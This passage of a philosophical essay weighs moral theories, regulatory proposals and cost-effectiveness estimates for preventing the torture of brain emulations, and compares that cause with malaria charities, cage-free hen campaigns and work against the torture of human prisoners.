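2. However many happy lives we add to the world, the addition is bad overall if enough slightly bad lives come with them.
3. Replacing those slightly bad lives with the terrible ones would make the addition even worse.
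4. So no number of happy lives can make up for the terrible ones.

The usual objection to the first step uses a long scale of pains, from a stubbed toe to fifty years of torture, in which each pain is barely worse than the one before. It seems better for one person to suffer any pain on the scale than for a million people to suffer the next one down. Repeating this comparison down the scale implies that enough stubbed toes are worse than fifty years of torture. Anyone who finds that absurd must say either that, somewhere on the scale, one person suffering a pain is worse than any number of people suffering a slightly milder one, or that A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C.

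Vinding accepts the jump, which he places at the point where the sufferer decides that nothing could make up for the pain. He accepts that a split second beyond that point is worse than any length of suffering just short of it. His line isn't arbitrary, but it depends on the victim's judgment, and an owner could edit an emulation so that it suffered just as intensely but always judged that something could make up for the pain. If the principle relies on that judgment, the edit would lower the priority of preventing the torture without making it hurt less. Vinding can avoid this by using intensity alone, as he already does for beings who can't make such judgments, but then he has to specify how intense the suffering must be.

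His principle requires an enormous effort against extreme suffering, but not necessarily against the torture of emulations. It gives equal priority to animals eaten alive, which he also discusses, and to people being tortured now. An advocate for emulations would still have to show that they will account for a large share of preventable extreme suffering. If the principle extends to risks in the simplest way, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a moment of extreme suffering would justify giving up any amount of happiness, however certain, which many people will find hard to accept.

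### Views that forbid torture but demand less of bystanders

Many people hold neither theory. They think torturing someone is wrong even if it would do some good, and that people should help others but needn't devote their lives to it. On this view, an emulation's owner must not torture it, whatever the benefits, but a stranger may donate spare money to a local museum instead of a campaign for emulations.

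On such a view, how much effort someone owes depends on their role. The laboratory that builds the first human emulation would have a much stronger duty to prevent its torture than a member of the public, because the laboratory's work would make the torture possible. A company that rents out computers might have a duty to check what its customers do with them. Governments have special duties too. The UN Convention against Torture already requires states to take effective measures to prevent torture in their territory, though it covers only torture that officials inflict or tolerate. So this view supports rules for builders of emulations and owners of computers, and a modest budget for working out those rules. It gives much less support to spending billions, especially while nobody has built an emulation.

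### Views that favour existing people

Some people think we have stronger duties to those who already exist than to those who might exist later. The neuroscientists' median forecast for the first human emulation is about 2125, when almost every adult alive today will be dead. If we had duties only to people alive now, we would therefore have duties to hardly any of the victims.

Some victims, however, might be copies of people alive now, scanned late in life or from preserved brains. If being copied is a way of surviving, people alive now could themselves be tortured. Also, most people who see no duty to create happy people still think it is wrong to create miserable ones. They can be indifferent to whether a society of happy emulations ever exists and still give full weight to every tortured emulation.

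The public seems to think that people who don't exist yet also matter. Caviola and colleagues found that participants considered it good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one. The strict view that only existing people matter is also hard to defend. If future people counted for nothing, it would not be wrong to bury a bomb under a school and set it to explode in 150 years.

### Whether torture is worse than equal pain

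Surgery without anaesthetic can hurt as much as torture, but most people think torture is worse. Two philosophers have given influential explanations of why.

In *Torture* (1978), Henry Shue argues that torture is an attack on someone who is already defenceless, whereas soldiers in battle can shoot back. He argues that talking rarely gives a prisoner under interrogation a real escape. Some prisoners know nothing, and the torturer can't be sure that a prisoner has told everything. Others could escape only by betraying what they care about most. When the aim is to terrify other people, the victim can't do anything to end the torture.

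This applies even more strongly to emulations. An emulation can't fight or hide, and it may be unable to faint or die. If its owner promises to stop the torture once it talks, it can't check whether the promise is true. It can't even tell whether this is the first time it has talked, because the owner could have reset it many times.

In *What's Wrong with Torture?* (2005), David Sussman argues that torture turns victims against themselves. Their own pain and fear push them to give in, so they feel complicit in their own abuse even though they are helpless. On his account, this self-betrayal makes torture worse than other ways of causing the same amount of pain.

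Sussman's argument would carry over to a faithful emulation of an adult, which would have loyalties to betray and a will that could be turned against itself. An owner could also make one copy choose which of the others to hurt. But a crude emulation might feel pain without being able to understand a demand or remember what it cared about. Torturing it would be wrong for Shue's reason, because it would be defenceless, but hardly for Sussman's. If the owner edited an emulation until it wanted to cooperate, it wouldn't experience its cooperation as a betrayal, although the editing might be a serious wrong of another kind.

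How the special wrong of torture should affect a budget depends on whether it makes the world worse or only gives people a special reason not to torture. If it makes the world worse, preventing an hour of torture is worth more than preventing an equally painful hour caused by a programming error. Otherwise, the two hours are equally worth preventing, and a donor should focus on whichever is cheaper to prevent. That might well be the errors, since developers who cause suffering by accident would often be glad to stop.

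### Minimising pain and opposing torture

The pessimist in the 2011 discussion suspected that moral theories which simply minimise pain are poor ones. This is right, at least for theories that minimise nothing else. Such a theory implies that painlessly killing everyone would be a great improvement, since the dead feel no pain. It gives weight to friendship and knowledge only as ways to reduce pain. It could even require torturing one emulation for an hour, if that would somehow prevent slightly more pain in total among a million people with mild headaches.

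But opposing torture doesn't require that theory. Someone replied to the pessimist that our actual values are probably better than "minimise pain" and may still include a strong preference against torture. Among the theorists above, classical utilitarians value happiness as well as the absence of pain, and Shue and Sussman object to much more about torture than the pain. People who forbid torture outright protect the victim more firmly than a pain-minimiser does, because they won't allow one person to be tortured to prevent a million headaches.

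The pessimist's doubt that people would give up much to prevent such torture is better supported. The AIMS results partly support it, since far more people would protect AIs from cruelty than would consider demonstrating for them. But most people never demonstrate for human prisoners either, and that doesn't mean they are indifferent to torture. Nearly half of Tomasik's respondents refused a trade-off that offered them as many happy years as they liked. However, they were thinking of their own suffering, and many might demand much less to let a stranger's copy suffer instead.

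### Stated and considered preferences

Surveys about emulations mostly record stated preferences, which are what people tell a researcher, rather than considered preferences, which are what they would hold after learning the relevant facts, thinking through what their answers imply and removing the contradictions. Few respondents will have thought about emulations before.

Caviola and colleagues found that participants cared about the average welfare in a population as well as the total. Some even preferred adding suffering people to a world where everyone was already miserable, as long as the new people suffered less and so raised the average. By that reasoning, torturing a million more emulations would be an improvement if they suffered slightly less than the existing victims. Hardly anyone would endorse that on reflection, and participants' preference for the population with the better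 total did become stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

Better surveys could get closer to considered preferences. Researchers could stipulate that an emulation suffers exactly as a human does, ask people which to spare, and then show them any contradictions in their answers. Researchers could also give people real money and let them donate it, which would be far better evidence of how much they care than a score out of 5.

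Even a survey of people's considered views wouldn't establish what they *ought* to value. If 90% of people said on reflection that an emulation's agony counts for a tenth of a human's, they could still be wrong. In many slave-owning societies, a careful survey would have found that free citizens gave little weight to a slave's pain. The slaves would have disagreed, but a survey of citizens would have left them out, and surveys today can't include emulations.

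If nearly everyone still finds an implication of a theory monstrous after thinking hard about it, that is some reason to doubt the theory, and philosophers routinely rely on such considered judgments. But how strong a reason it is depends on the quality of the thinking, which surveying more people doesn't improve. Surveys are more useful for predicting which protections voters would support. On the AIMS figures, a law against tormenting sentient AIs for pleasure would be much easier to pass than a large budget for enforcing it.

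## Proposals for preventing the torture of emulations, and how they might fail

Voters might well support a law against tormenting emulations, but it would protect nobody unless someone could enforce it. The "fraction averted" in the formula depends on what measures laboratories, engineers and governments could take, and on how well those measures would work against people determined to evade them. Nobody has tried any of them on an emulation that could suffer, so the evidence comes from animal laboratories, computer security and human prisons.

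| Proposal | How it would work | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rules | Researchers treat an emulation like the animal or person it copies | Paperwork and abandoned experiments | A torturer won't apply for a licence |
| Detection | Operators keep the emulation out of states that mark suffering | Research on the markers; fewer permitted designs | The operator has to want to prevent suffering |
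| Security | Encryption and special hardware keep thieves out | Dearer, less convenient computers | Nobody can recall a leaked file |
| Law | Emulations gain legal protection, and inspectors check computers | Privacy | Home computers are hard to police |
| Restraint | Governments ban the research | Lost medicine and science | The work may move elsewhere or go underground |

### Rules for laboratories

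The first emulations that can suffer will probably be animals in research laboratories. Sandberg proposed that researchers treat a virtual animal by analogy with a real one. He told Live Science that they could spare it pain by leaving the pain systems out of the model or by giving it virtual painkillers. A real painkiller spreads through the body and has side effects, whereas a virtual one could alter only the relevant simulated receptors. In an interview carried by MacSurfer, Sandberg says virtual painkillers might work much better than real ones.

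Britain already has a system that Parliament could extend to emulations. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, an experiment on a living vertebrate or an octopus requires licences for the project, for each researcher and technician, and for the establishment. The applicant has to weigh the harms against the benefits. Researchers must also follow the "Three Rs": replacement (avoid using animals), reduction (use fewer) and refinement (cause less pain). With emulations, a laboratory could study an isolated piece of cortex instead of a whole brain, run a painful test a hundred times instead of ten thousand, and give painkillers. But scientists want emulated mice partly to replace real ones, and if an emulated mouse counts for as much as a real one, the swap helps only if the emulation suffers less.

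Regulators would also have to decide which models need a licence, and the number of neurons is a poor guide. Spaun, a model from the University of Waterloo, has 2.5 million neurons and can solve simple problems, but it is barely embodied. CyberChild, designed by Rodney Cotterill, has only 21 neurons in each brain region, but it connects many regions into something more like a whole organism, and Sandberg has singled it out as a worry. In the MacSurfer interview, he looks at activity instead, saying that a model whose activity resembles an epileptic seizure is probably not conscious but is getting closer to something worrying.

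Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that review boards would do much for emulations. Some research on the boards that review human experiments is very critical, and other researchers complain that nobody has a workable way to tell whether the boards protect anyone. America's Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and a legislature could just as easily exclude emulations. Gizmodo notes that emulations would also have no representatives on ethics committees, which is already true of mice.

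Even good rules would mainly prevent painful experiments and accidental agony. A sadist with a stolen file will not ask a committee for permission.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Painkillers help only if researchers know when an emulation needs them. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent, which has three parts:

1. **Access.** Nobody may create an advanced digital system unless it passes a test. There must be a possible series of small replacements that leads from a normally functioning human to the system, changes no more than a tenth of it at a time, and preserves its functional organisation throughout.
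2. **Monitor.** Operators track the system's functional states and compare them with those that accompany suffering in people. These include complaints and other behaviour, but also patterns of brain activity.
3. **Prevent.** Operators keep the system out of those states, either by controlling what reaches its senses or by changing how it processes what it senses.

The access test relies on the dancing qualia argument, which concludes only that if the system is conscious at all, its experiences are similar to those of the matching human. That is enough for the test, because a system that isn't conscious can't suffer. Saad and Bradley also don't need functionalism to be true of every possible machine. They leave open that a copy made of materials that could never connect to living neurons might feel something quite different, but the test would exclude such a copy.

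Builders would still have to show that the series of replacements is possible. They would have to argue from neuroscience, chemistry and computer models, which Saad and Bradley consider a formidable technical problem. They couldn't show it by making the replacements, because the half-replaced brains would also be advanced systems, which the rule forbids until they have passed.

The strategy also forbids removing the emulation's "pain center", even though that sounds safest, because the result would no longer match any normal human and nobody could infer what it felt. Saad and Bradley discuss relaxing the rule so that engineers could imitate patients who recognise pain but don't mind it, or shift the whole scale of feeling. Suppose human experiences run from −10 (agony) to +10 (bliss). Adding 11 to each would turn the worst into +1 and the best into +21, and the gaps between them would stay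 the same. The emulation would still prefer a cool drink to a burn, but the burn would be mildly pleasant. It is unclear whether a pleasant burn would still make someone pull away. Anyone who could shift the scale up could also shift it down by 11, which would make every experience unpleasant.

The strategy may be harder to follow when developing the first emulation than when running a finished one. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma in 2080 from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind barely works. The engineers adjust it by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mental processes resemble dreaming or psychosis. Coherent thought takes about another million years. The access test would presumably forbid the early Emmas,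 because they don't match any normally functioning human, but the company has no other way to develop the final one. An emulation copied from a single brain might need far less adjustment, but probably still some.

Bradley and Saad also argue that confining an emulation, watching it and modifying its goals can each wrong it, even when the purpose is to protect humans. The argument also applies when the purpose is to protect emulations. An operator who monitors a mind closely enough to guarantee that it never suffers can see everything it feels. Most people would accept such monitoring if the alternative were torture, but they might not accept it for life merely because torture was possible.

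Despite its difficulties, this is the most carefully worked-out proposal for operators who want to prevent suffering. It would not stop an operator who wants to cause suffering, and might even help them, because they could deliberately produce the brain states it lists as ones to avoid.

### Checking a program without running it

The pessimist of 2011 thought it might be impossible to find out whether a program tortures someone without running it. Something similar is provably true for arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, implies that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So if torture depends on what a program does, no method can reliably detect it in every program.

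But inspectors don't have to classify every possible program, because a regulator could refuse permission for any they can't check, as building authorities do with structural designs. It could require an emulation's builders to show which brain they copied, what they changed and what sensory inputs they will give it. If those inputs include the nerve signals of third-degree burns, inspectors can tell before the program starts that the emulated person would suffer.

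Some checking would still have to happen while the emulation runs. If a monitor examined it every tenth of a second of subjective time and paused it at the first sign of agony, the emulation would suffer for about a tenth of a second instead of, say, an hour. Inspectors could also read the records of an earlier run, which would hurt nobody unless stored states alone are enough for suffering.

These methods all require an owner who cooperates, or at least one who hasn't disguised the program. If the owner scrambles the code and encrypts the inputs, an inspector may be unable to tell whether the program is running a tortured person or forecasting the weather.

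### Keeping emulations from thieves

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that whether emulation would be catastrophic for humanity depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to their computers' processing time, but it could destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. They tentatively recommend open research and free software, assuming operators can keep the computers secure. If the computers are hopelessly insecure, they think openness may make things worse.

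Theft of processing time matters less for torture, because a torturer with his own computer doesn't need to steal any. He still needs a victim, so the emulation file needs guarding. Publishing the software lets outsiders look for weaknesses in the safeguards, but publishing a person's emulation gives any torturer a copy of that person.

Sandberg has suggested running emulations in encrypted form, or on tamper-resistant hardware. The hardware could hold the key needed to read the file, so a thief who copied only the file couldn't use it. This might work well against ordinary thieves, but it wouldn't restrain whoever controls the key, usually the operator. Encryption would also hide a tortured emulation from inspectors.

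Theft is also unusually hard to put right, because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. The protection therefore has to hold for as long as anyone might want to run the emulation. Work on the problem is at an early stage. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations*, published in Dragonsphere Report, a personal newsletter devoted to preventing "hell simulations", tentatively assumes that the mathematics used to secure other computations will also apply to conscious ones. It concedes that nobody knows what an emulation will look like.

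### Legal status

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law. Legislators in these states were probably not thinking of emulations, but a court could easily decide that an emulation is a kind of artificial intelligence.

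The law could give emulations some protection without making them legal persons. Dogs aren't legal persons, but in many countries people can go to prison for torturing them. A rule like Ohio's would be a greater obstacle than one like Utah's, because a court that must treat software as nonsentient can't find that an emulation suffered.

An emulation without legal personhood can't sue, sign a contract or own property. Sandberg thinks an emulated person should own the hardware it runs on, or have legal protection for it, because the hardware is in a sense its body. A human trustee could hold the hardware on its behalf. Paying for the hardware might be a bigger problem, since even a simple human model would need thousands of today's GPUs.

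For emulated animals, Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on the victim's behalf and keep part of the damages. This would pay people to look for abuse, but it would also give them a reason to hope for it. He suggests that companies selling liability insurance to builders might help limit that temptation.

### Inspecting private computers

Secret emulations should be easiest to find at first, when they need large computers. If a human emulation needs 4,500 GPUs and each uses about a kilowatt, it will draw 4.5 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. Chomanski mentions energy use as one way to discover clandestine laboratories. A government could license large data centres and require them to know roughly what their customers run, without searching anyone's home.

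If computing becomes cheap enough to run an emulation at home, enforcement will intrude much more on privacy. Suppose a country has 10 million capable home computers, and 1,000 of them contain tortured emulations. An automatic scanner flags 99% of those 1,000 machines and only 0.1% of the rest. It will correctly flag 990 machines and wrongly flag about 10,000, so the police will search about ten innocent households for every offender they catch. These numbers are invented, and there is no reason to expect a scanner this accurate.

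A compulsory scanner would also create a way into every home computer, which a government could use against dissidents and a criminal could use to steal emulations. Some people would accept this to prevent millions of hours of torture. Others would say that it gives the government the powers of a police state to deal with a few offenders. The dispute is partly about how many victims a single home computer can hold, since the case for inspection is much stronger if the number is ten thousand than if it is one.

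### Metzinger's moratorium

If protecting emulations is so hard, perhaps nobody should make them. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. His argument has three main steps:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Artificial consciousness could increase it dramatically and irreversibly.
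3. There is no good theory of consciousness or suffering that applies to machines, so nobody can calculate the risk, and it is unethical to run incalculable risks of this size.

The ban would come with a research programme whose results could end the ban early or extend it past 2050. Metzinger thinks a being can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have some states that feel bad, and experience those states as simply real, unable to recognise them as representations produced by its own mind. Engineers could therefore prevent suffering by reliably blocking any one of these conditions. This may help designers of other machines, but a faithful emulation of a human would meet all four because humans do.

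In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) objects that Metzinger makes a category error, like saying that the number two is blue, by applying what he knows about the suffering of living creatures to conscious machines that exist only in the imagination. Krzanowski accepts such speculation in philosophy but not as grounds for a worldwide ban.

Krzanowski's objection is weak against a ban on emulation. Metzinger's argument requires only a serious possibility that artificial systems would suffer, and governments regularly regulate to prevent harms that haven't happened yet. Suffering is also more plausible in an emulation than in an arbitrary imagined machine, because an emulation's makers set out to copy the organisation of a brain that suffers. Krzanowski's doubt about how much anyone should do because of a bare possibility is more convincing, since a great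 deal of research would have to stop if every incalculable risk justified a ban.

If the neuroscientists' forecasts are right, a ban that ended in 2050 would probably expire decades before anyone could emulate a human, though it might delay emulated mice. It would have more effect if AI made emulation possible sooner. It would also be hard to decide what a ban should cover, because emulation builders need the same brain maps that other scientists want for studying disease.

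Metzinger acknowledges two dangers in his plan. Malicious people could use a better understanding of suffering to cause it more effectively, a point he credits to Vinding. The research needed to prevent artificial suffering might also be the first to create it.

### The man with the switch

Chomanski rejects a ban because it would give up any benefits of emulation and might encourage a black market. He also rejects unrestricted research because it would let bad people gain complete power over others. He uses a thought experiment, in which a genie visits a man called Balthasar, to work out what might make such power acceptable.

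Balthasar's world contains many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. The genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child will have an undetectable implant that can change its mood, intelligence and personality, or kill it at the press of a button. Only Balthasar will control the implant, for as long as the child lives. If he refuses the offer, the child will never exist.

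In the first version of the thought experiment, everyone always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept the device in this version, because he will never abuse it. In the second, nearly everyone is selfish and many enjoy hurting people. Accepting would then be wrong, and no institution could fix this, because its staff would be just as cruel. Most real people are between these extremes, and whether Balthasar may accept the device depends on what stops him from misusing it.

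Balthasar stands for a scientist who creates an emulation. In all three worlds the child is equally vulnerable and the device is the same, so Chomanski concludes that vulnerability doesn't by itself make the creation wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on whether others can be expected to exploit the vulnerability, and in the real world that depends largely on institutions. Someone could reply that total control over an adult is wrong even if the controller never uses it. Many people think, for example, that owning slaves was wrong even for a kind master. Chomanski grants that lasting vulnerability is bad for adults, but he doesn't think it always outweighs the value of a decent life.

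The obvious safeguards are to license the creators of emulations, monitor them and punish abuse. Chomanski worries that the officials doing this would be ordinary people too. If scientists can't be trusted with power over emulations, there is little reason to trust inspectors with it. He compares the proposal with child protection, where several studies found that mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Children also have advantages that emulations would lack, such as parents who usually love them.

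### Competing protectors

Chomanski's alternative is for emulations to earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them. By his definition, one person is extremely vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, only the second can supply it, and the second is free to withhold it. The first becomes less vulnerable if several independent people can supply it. An emulation whose agency treated it badly could move to another. Rival agencies would have a reason to watch for mistreatment, because every unhappy emulation would be a potential customer. Countries could also compete for emulations by offering them citizenship in return for taxes.

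Protection agencies have an advantage over a single regulator, since they don't depend on anyone's goodwill. They might suit the emulated workers Hanson expects, who would earn wages, though too little to spend much on protection. They work much less well for the victims of torture. A copy in a sadist's basement has no income, can't contact an agency and may not know that agencies exist. Chomanski's partial answer is that if emulation preserves a person's identity, people could sign a contract with an agency before they are scanned. The contract could require the agency to hunt for stolen copies, but nobody would have paid to protect an emulated animal or a mind built from many people's scans.

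### The case for one guardian

One argument for central control is that it could protect victims who can't pay, just as police protect children who have never earned anything and didn't choose who protects them. A single authority could also set one standard for every computer. Competing jurisdictions would let torturers choose among them too, and a country that wanted their money could offer them privacy, much as tax havens do.

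The risk of leaks strengthens the case against adding guardians. Suppose each guardian has a 2% chance each year of leaking an emulation's file in a form that anyone can run. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is then 18% with one guardian and 87% with ten independent guardians. If one leaked emulation is enough to supply every torturer, adding guardians makes it much more likely that they all get a copy.

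The risk that the guardian itself becomes abusive is a reason not to have only one. If the only authority turns cruel, or a government that tortures prisoners takes control of it, every emulation is at its mercy and none can leave. Democracies usually guard against such abuse by letting citizens challenge what officials do, but Chomanski doubts that voters would know or care enough about emulations to do so. Large majorities say that sentient AIs deserve protection from cruelty, but they might still not check whether the inspectors were doing their jobs.

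So the better choice depends on which failure is more likely. Competition is better when the main danger is a bad guardian and the emulations can leave, while central control is better when the main danger is a leaked file or a lawless jurisdiction. For torture, a single prohibition enforced by several independent inspectors looks more promising than either, because emulations could get help from more than one body and torturers could not choose which laws applied to them.

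### What has worked for human prisoners

Efforts to prevent the torture of humans offer some evidence about inspection. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries, including Norway, Turkey, Ethiopia and Peru, over the thirty years to 2014. They sorted preventive measures into four groups: detention procedures, prosecution of torturers, independent monitoring of detention sites, and ways for victims to complain. For each measure, they distinguished what the law required from what officials did. They also scored how common and how severe torture was, and used statistics to find which measures were associated with less of it.

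Officials' actual practices mattered far more than the law. Detention practices had the strongest effect, especially holding people only in official places, telling their families, and giving them prompt access to a lawyer, a doctor and a judge. Prosecution had the next strongest effect, followed by monitoring. Complaints procedures had no measurable effect.

The study is good evidence that torture can be prevented, though it doesn't prove that these safeguards caused all of the improvement. Governments that follow them may already want to stop torture, and researchers can score only reported torture. Most of the successful safeguards have an equivalent for emulations, but each equivalent is weaker in some way.

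| Safeguard for prisoners | Equivalent for emulations | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| No secret detention | Emulations run only on registered computers | A file is much easier to hide than a prisoner |
| Telling the family | Operators notify the original or a named guardian whenever they start a copy | A thief will notify nobody |
| Access to a lawyer | An outside advocate can speak to any running copy | The operator can present a different copy |
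| Medical examination | An independent expert examines memory and activity records | The operator can restore an earlier file and forge the records |
| Prompt appearance before a judge | Review within a fixed amount of subjective time | At 100 times human speed, a 48-hour limit would allow 200 days of torture |

The finding about law and practice probably transfers best to emulations. A law that criminalizes torturing emulations will achieve little if nobody knows which computers are running them, and a complaints office will achieve even less if victims can't reach it. A working register of large computers, with unannounced inspections, would be closer to the measures that helped prisoners.

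Carver and Handley studied torture by officials, whose superiors can order them to keep a register or let a lawyer in. Their results are therefore most relevant to emulations held by governments, laboratories and large companies. Someone running a stolen emulation on a powerful home computer has no superior to give such orders, so the record of policing child abuse imagery is the better guide for such offenders.

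## Estimates of what prevention is worth beside other causes

Suppose a funder offers $1 million for whichever registers, inspections and research seem most likely to protect emulations. The formula turns guesses about each factor into a price per hour of torture averted. The numbers here only illustrate the method:

- There is a 20% chance that someone builds a human emulation.
- There is a 50% chance that such an emulation can suffer.
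- If it can, and nobody makes the extra effort, there will be a million hours of torture.
- The $1 million averts one thousandth of those hours.

The money then averts an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 100 hours, at $10,000 per hour. If ten billion hours are at stake instead of a million, it averts an expected million hours, at $1 per hour.

Both totals are plausible. A thousand offenders who each tortured one victim for ten hours a week would reach a million hours in about two years. A hundred rich offenders who each left 10,000 tortured copies running day and night would pass ten billion hours in a little over a year. The $1 million would avert an expected one thousandth of the torture if, for example, it raised the chance of an inspection system by one percentage point and that system would avert a tenth of the torture.

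The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others as they were in the first calculation.

| Factor | Low value | High value | Price per hour averted | Price changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(built) | 10% | 90% | $20,000 to $2,200 | 9 |
| P(can suffer \| built) | 5% | 88% | $100,000 to $5,700 | 18 |
| Hours at stake | 1 million | 10 billion | $10,000 to $1 | 10,000 |
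| Fraction averted | One in a million | One in a hundred | $10 million to $1,000 | 10,000 |

The values for P(built) and the 88% come from the expert surveys. The 5% comes from *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The article gives 5% as the lowest probability anyone should assign to conscious digital minds being possible, and its author personally assigns at least about 50%.

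An hour costs $200 million with every factor at its low value and about a cent with every factor at its high value. The one-cent figure is especially unlikely, since the futures with the most torture are probably the hardest to police. But the table still shows which disagreements matter. Going from doubting that emulations can suffer to being nearly sure of it changes the cost much less than deciding that a few offenders will want thousands of victims each.

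The evidence is weakest on the two factors that matter most, the hours at stake and the fraction averted. Hundreds of neuroscientists have given dates for emulation, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a copied brain could feel. But the evidence on the hours at stake is limited to a few small experiments on sadism and some crime figures about other victims. The best evidence on the fraction averted is Carver and Handley's study of human prisoners, and no one can infer from it what $1 million would do for emulations.

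Research has a different kind of value because it can change how other people spend their money. Suppose a foundation will have $100 million to spend later, and its best option besides protecting emulations averts equally bad suffering at $50 an hour, or 2 million hours in all. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that protecting emulations would cost only $1 an hour. If $1 million of research now were certain to show this when true, the foundation would in that case switch and avert 100 million hours instead of 2 million. The research would therefore avert an expected 4.9 million additional hours, at about 20 cents each.

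Even with a 1% chance of discovering the truth, the research would add 49,000 hours, more than the 20,000 that the $1 million could avert at $50 each. If the chance were below about 0.4%, the foundation would do better to skip the research. This calculation also assumes that the research never misleads anyone, which is optimistic for a subject with so little data.

### Children's lives

Charities that fight malaria and vitamin A deficiency have much better evidence that they work. GiveWell (2021), which looks for the programmes that do the most good per dollar, estimates on a page last updated in November 2025 that its four top programmes save a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average. According to its *Our Top Charities*, the evidence is exceptionally strong for three of them and very strong for the fourth.

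Comparing the prevention of torture with saving a child's life requires a view on how many hours of torture are as bad as the child's death. If preventing an hour of torture costs $10,000, the $5,000 that would save a child's life would prevent only half an hour, and few people would hesitate to save the child. If it costs $1, the same money would prevent 5,000 hours, or almost seven months of continuous torture. Many people would then find the choice agonising, and some would choose to prevent the torture.

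If 1,000 hours of torture are as bad as a child's death, GiveWell's figures are equivalent to $3.50 to $5.50 per hour of torture prevented. With the other numbers unchanged, emulations would then be the better cause only if two or three billion hours were at stake. If 100 hours are as bad as a child's death, a tenth as many hours would be enough.

Averages can also mislead because the next donation may achieve less than the last one. In March 2024, GiveWell made two grants for the same malaria medicine, one in a Nigerian state at about $3,500 per life saved and one in Togo at about $6,500. The cost of protecting emulations would probably rise in the same way, perhaps faster, once a few researchers had worked on the obvious questions.

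This matters most for anyone who wants to make emulations a leading global priority. In July 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving raised its contribution to GiveWell's recommended programmes for the year from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). At $5,000 a life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. The true number will be lower, since GiveWell expects the cost of saving a life to rise when it has more to spend, but a billion dollars spent on emulations would have to do more good than that.

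### Hens in cages

Campaigns for farmed animals are a closer match, because they also aim to reduce suffering in beings whose inner lives people dispute. The Humane League presses companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League*, a 2025 review, estimates that the group's work to make companies keep their promises helps about 11 hens per dollar. The Humane League's own estimate is about two hens spared from cages per dollar between 2015 and 2024. A member of its staff says in the group's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* that this estimate is deliberately conservative.

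*Welfare Footprint Project*, a post about a research group that measures how long animals spend in pain, reports that a hen in a cage-free aviary spends an average of 275 fewer hours in "disabling" pain than she would in a conventional cage. Pain at this level can leave an animal unresponsive to its surroundings and often takes strong drugs to relieve. At two hens per dollar, each dollar averts 550 hours of such pain.

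But torture is closer to the group's worst category, "excruciating" pain, and cage-free farming hardly reduces the time hens spend in it. *Improving hen welfare* estimates a reduction of 36 seconds per hen, which may be due to chance. If the reduction is real, preventing an hour of excruciating pain costs $50 at two hens per dollar and about $9 at 11 hens per dollar.

So the comparison depends on the donor's view of milder pain. At $1 an hour, a dollar for emulations averts one hour of torture, while a dollar for hens averts 550 hours of disabling pain and 72 seconds of excruciating pain. A donor who follows Vinding in giving absolute priority to extreme suffering would choose the emulations. A donor who adds up all pain would choose the hens unless an hour of torture were about 550 times as bad as an hour of a hen's disabling pain. If doubts about hens' minds or moral weight lead the donor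 to count their pain a tenth as much as equally intense human pain, the hour of torture needs to be only about 55 times as bad as an hour of disabling human pain. With a million hours at stake, the donor would choose the hens on any of these views.

Converting the welfare of hens into human terms is no more reliable. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* estimates that such campaigns avert the equivalent of 1.6 to 4.6 lost years of healthy human life per dollar. If a child saved by GiveWell's programmes gains 60 healthy years, those programmes avert between 0.01 and 0.02 lost years per dollar, so the chicken campaigns avert roughly 100 to 400 times as much. However, the same author's previous estimate for chickens was three to nine times higher. Animal Charity Evaluators gave its own estimates only moderate weight, largely because it is hard to know what companies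 would have done without the campaigns. These figures are uncertain even though the campaigns have already won thousands of promises from companies, so estimates for emulations can hardly deserve more trust.

### People being tortured now

The fairest comparison is with the torture of living people, because the harm is of the same kind. It is certain that these victims exist and can suffer, so those two factors in the formula equal 1. If there is a 20% chance that minds will be emulated and a 50% chance that emulations can suffer, a campaign for prisoners has a tenfold advantage before the other factors are considered.

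I know of no measured cost of averting an hour of human torture that is as solid as GiveWell's cost of saving a life, so I use another invented example. A charity spends $1 million a year on lawyers who visit police stations, through which 10,000 detainees pass. Without the lawyers, one detainee in twenty would be tortured for an average of four hours, or 2,000 hours in total. The lawyers halve this, averting 1,000 hours at $1,000 each. Protecting emulations would match that price if about ten million hours were at stake.

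Preventing the torture of human prisoners has further advantages as a cause. It can spare people decades of suffering afterwards, which an emulation reset to an earlier file would not experience. A charity for emulations might work for fifty years without learning whether it had helped anyone, whereas the charity for prisoners can interview former detainees, find out whether the police have changed their behaviour and move its lawyers if they haven't.

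| What the money does | Price | What one must decide to compare it |
|---|---|---|
| Protects emulations, with a million hours at stake | $10,000 per hour of torture | – |
| Protects emulations, with ten billion hours at stake | $1 per hour of torture | – |
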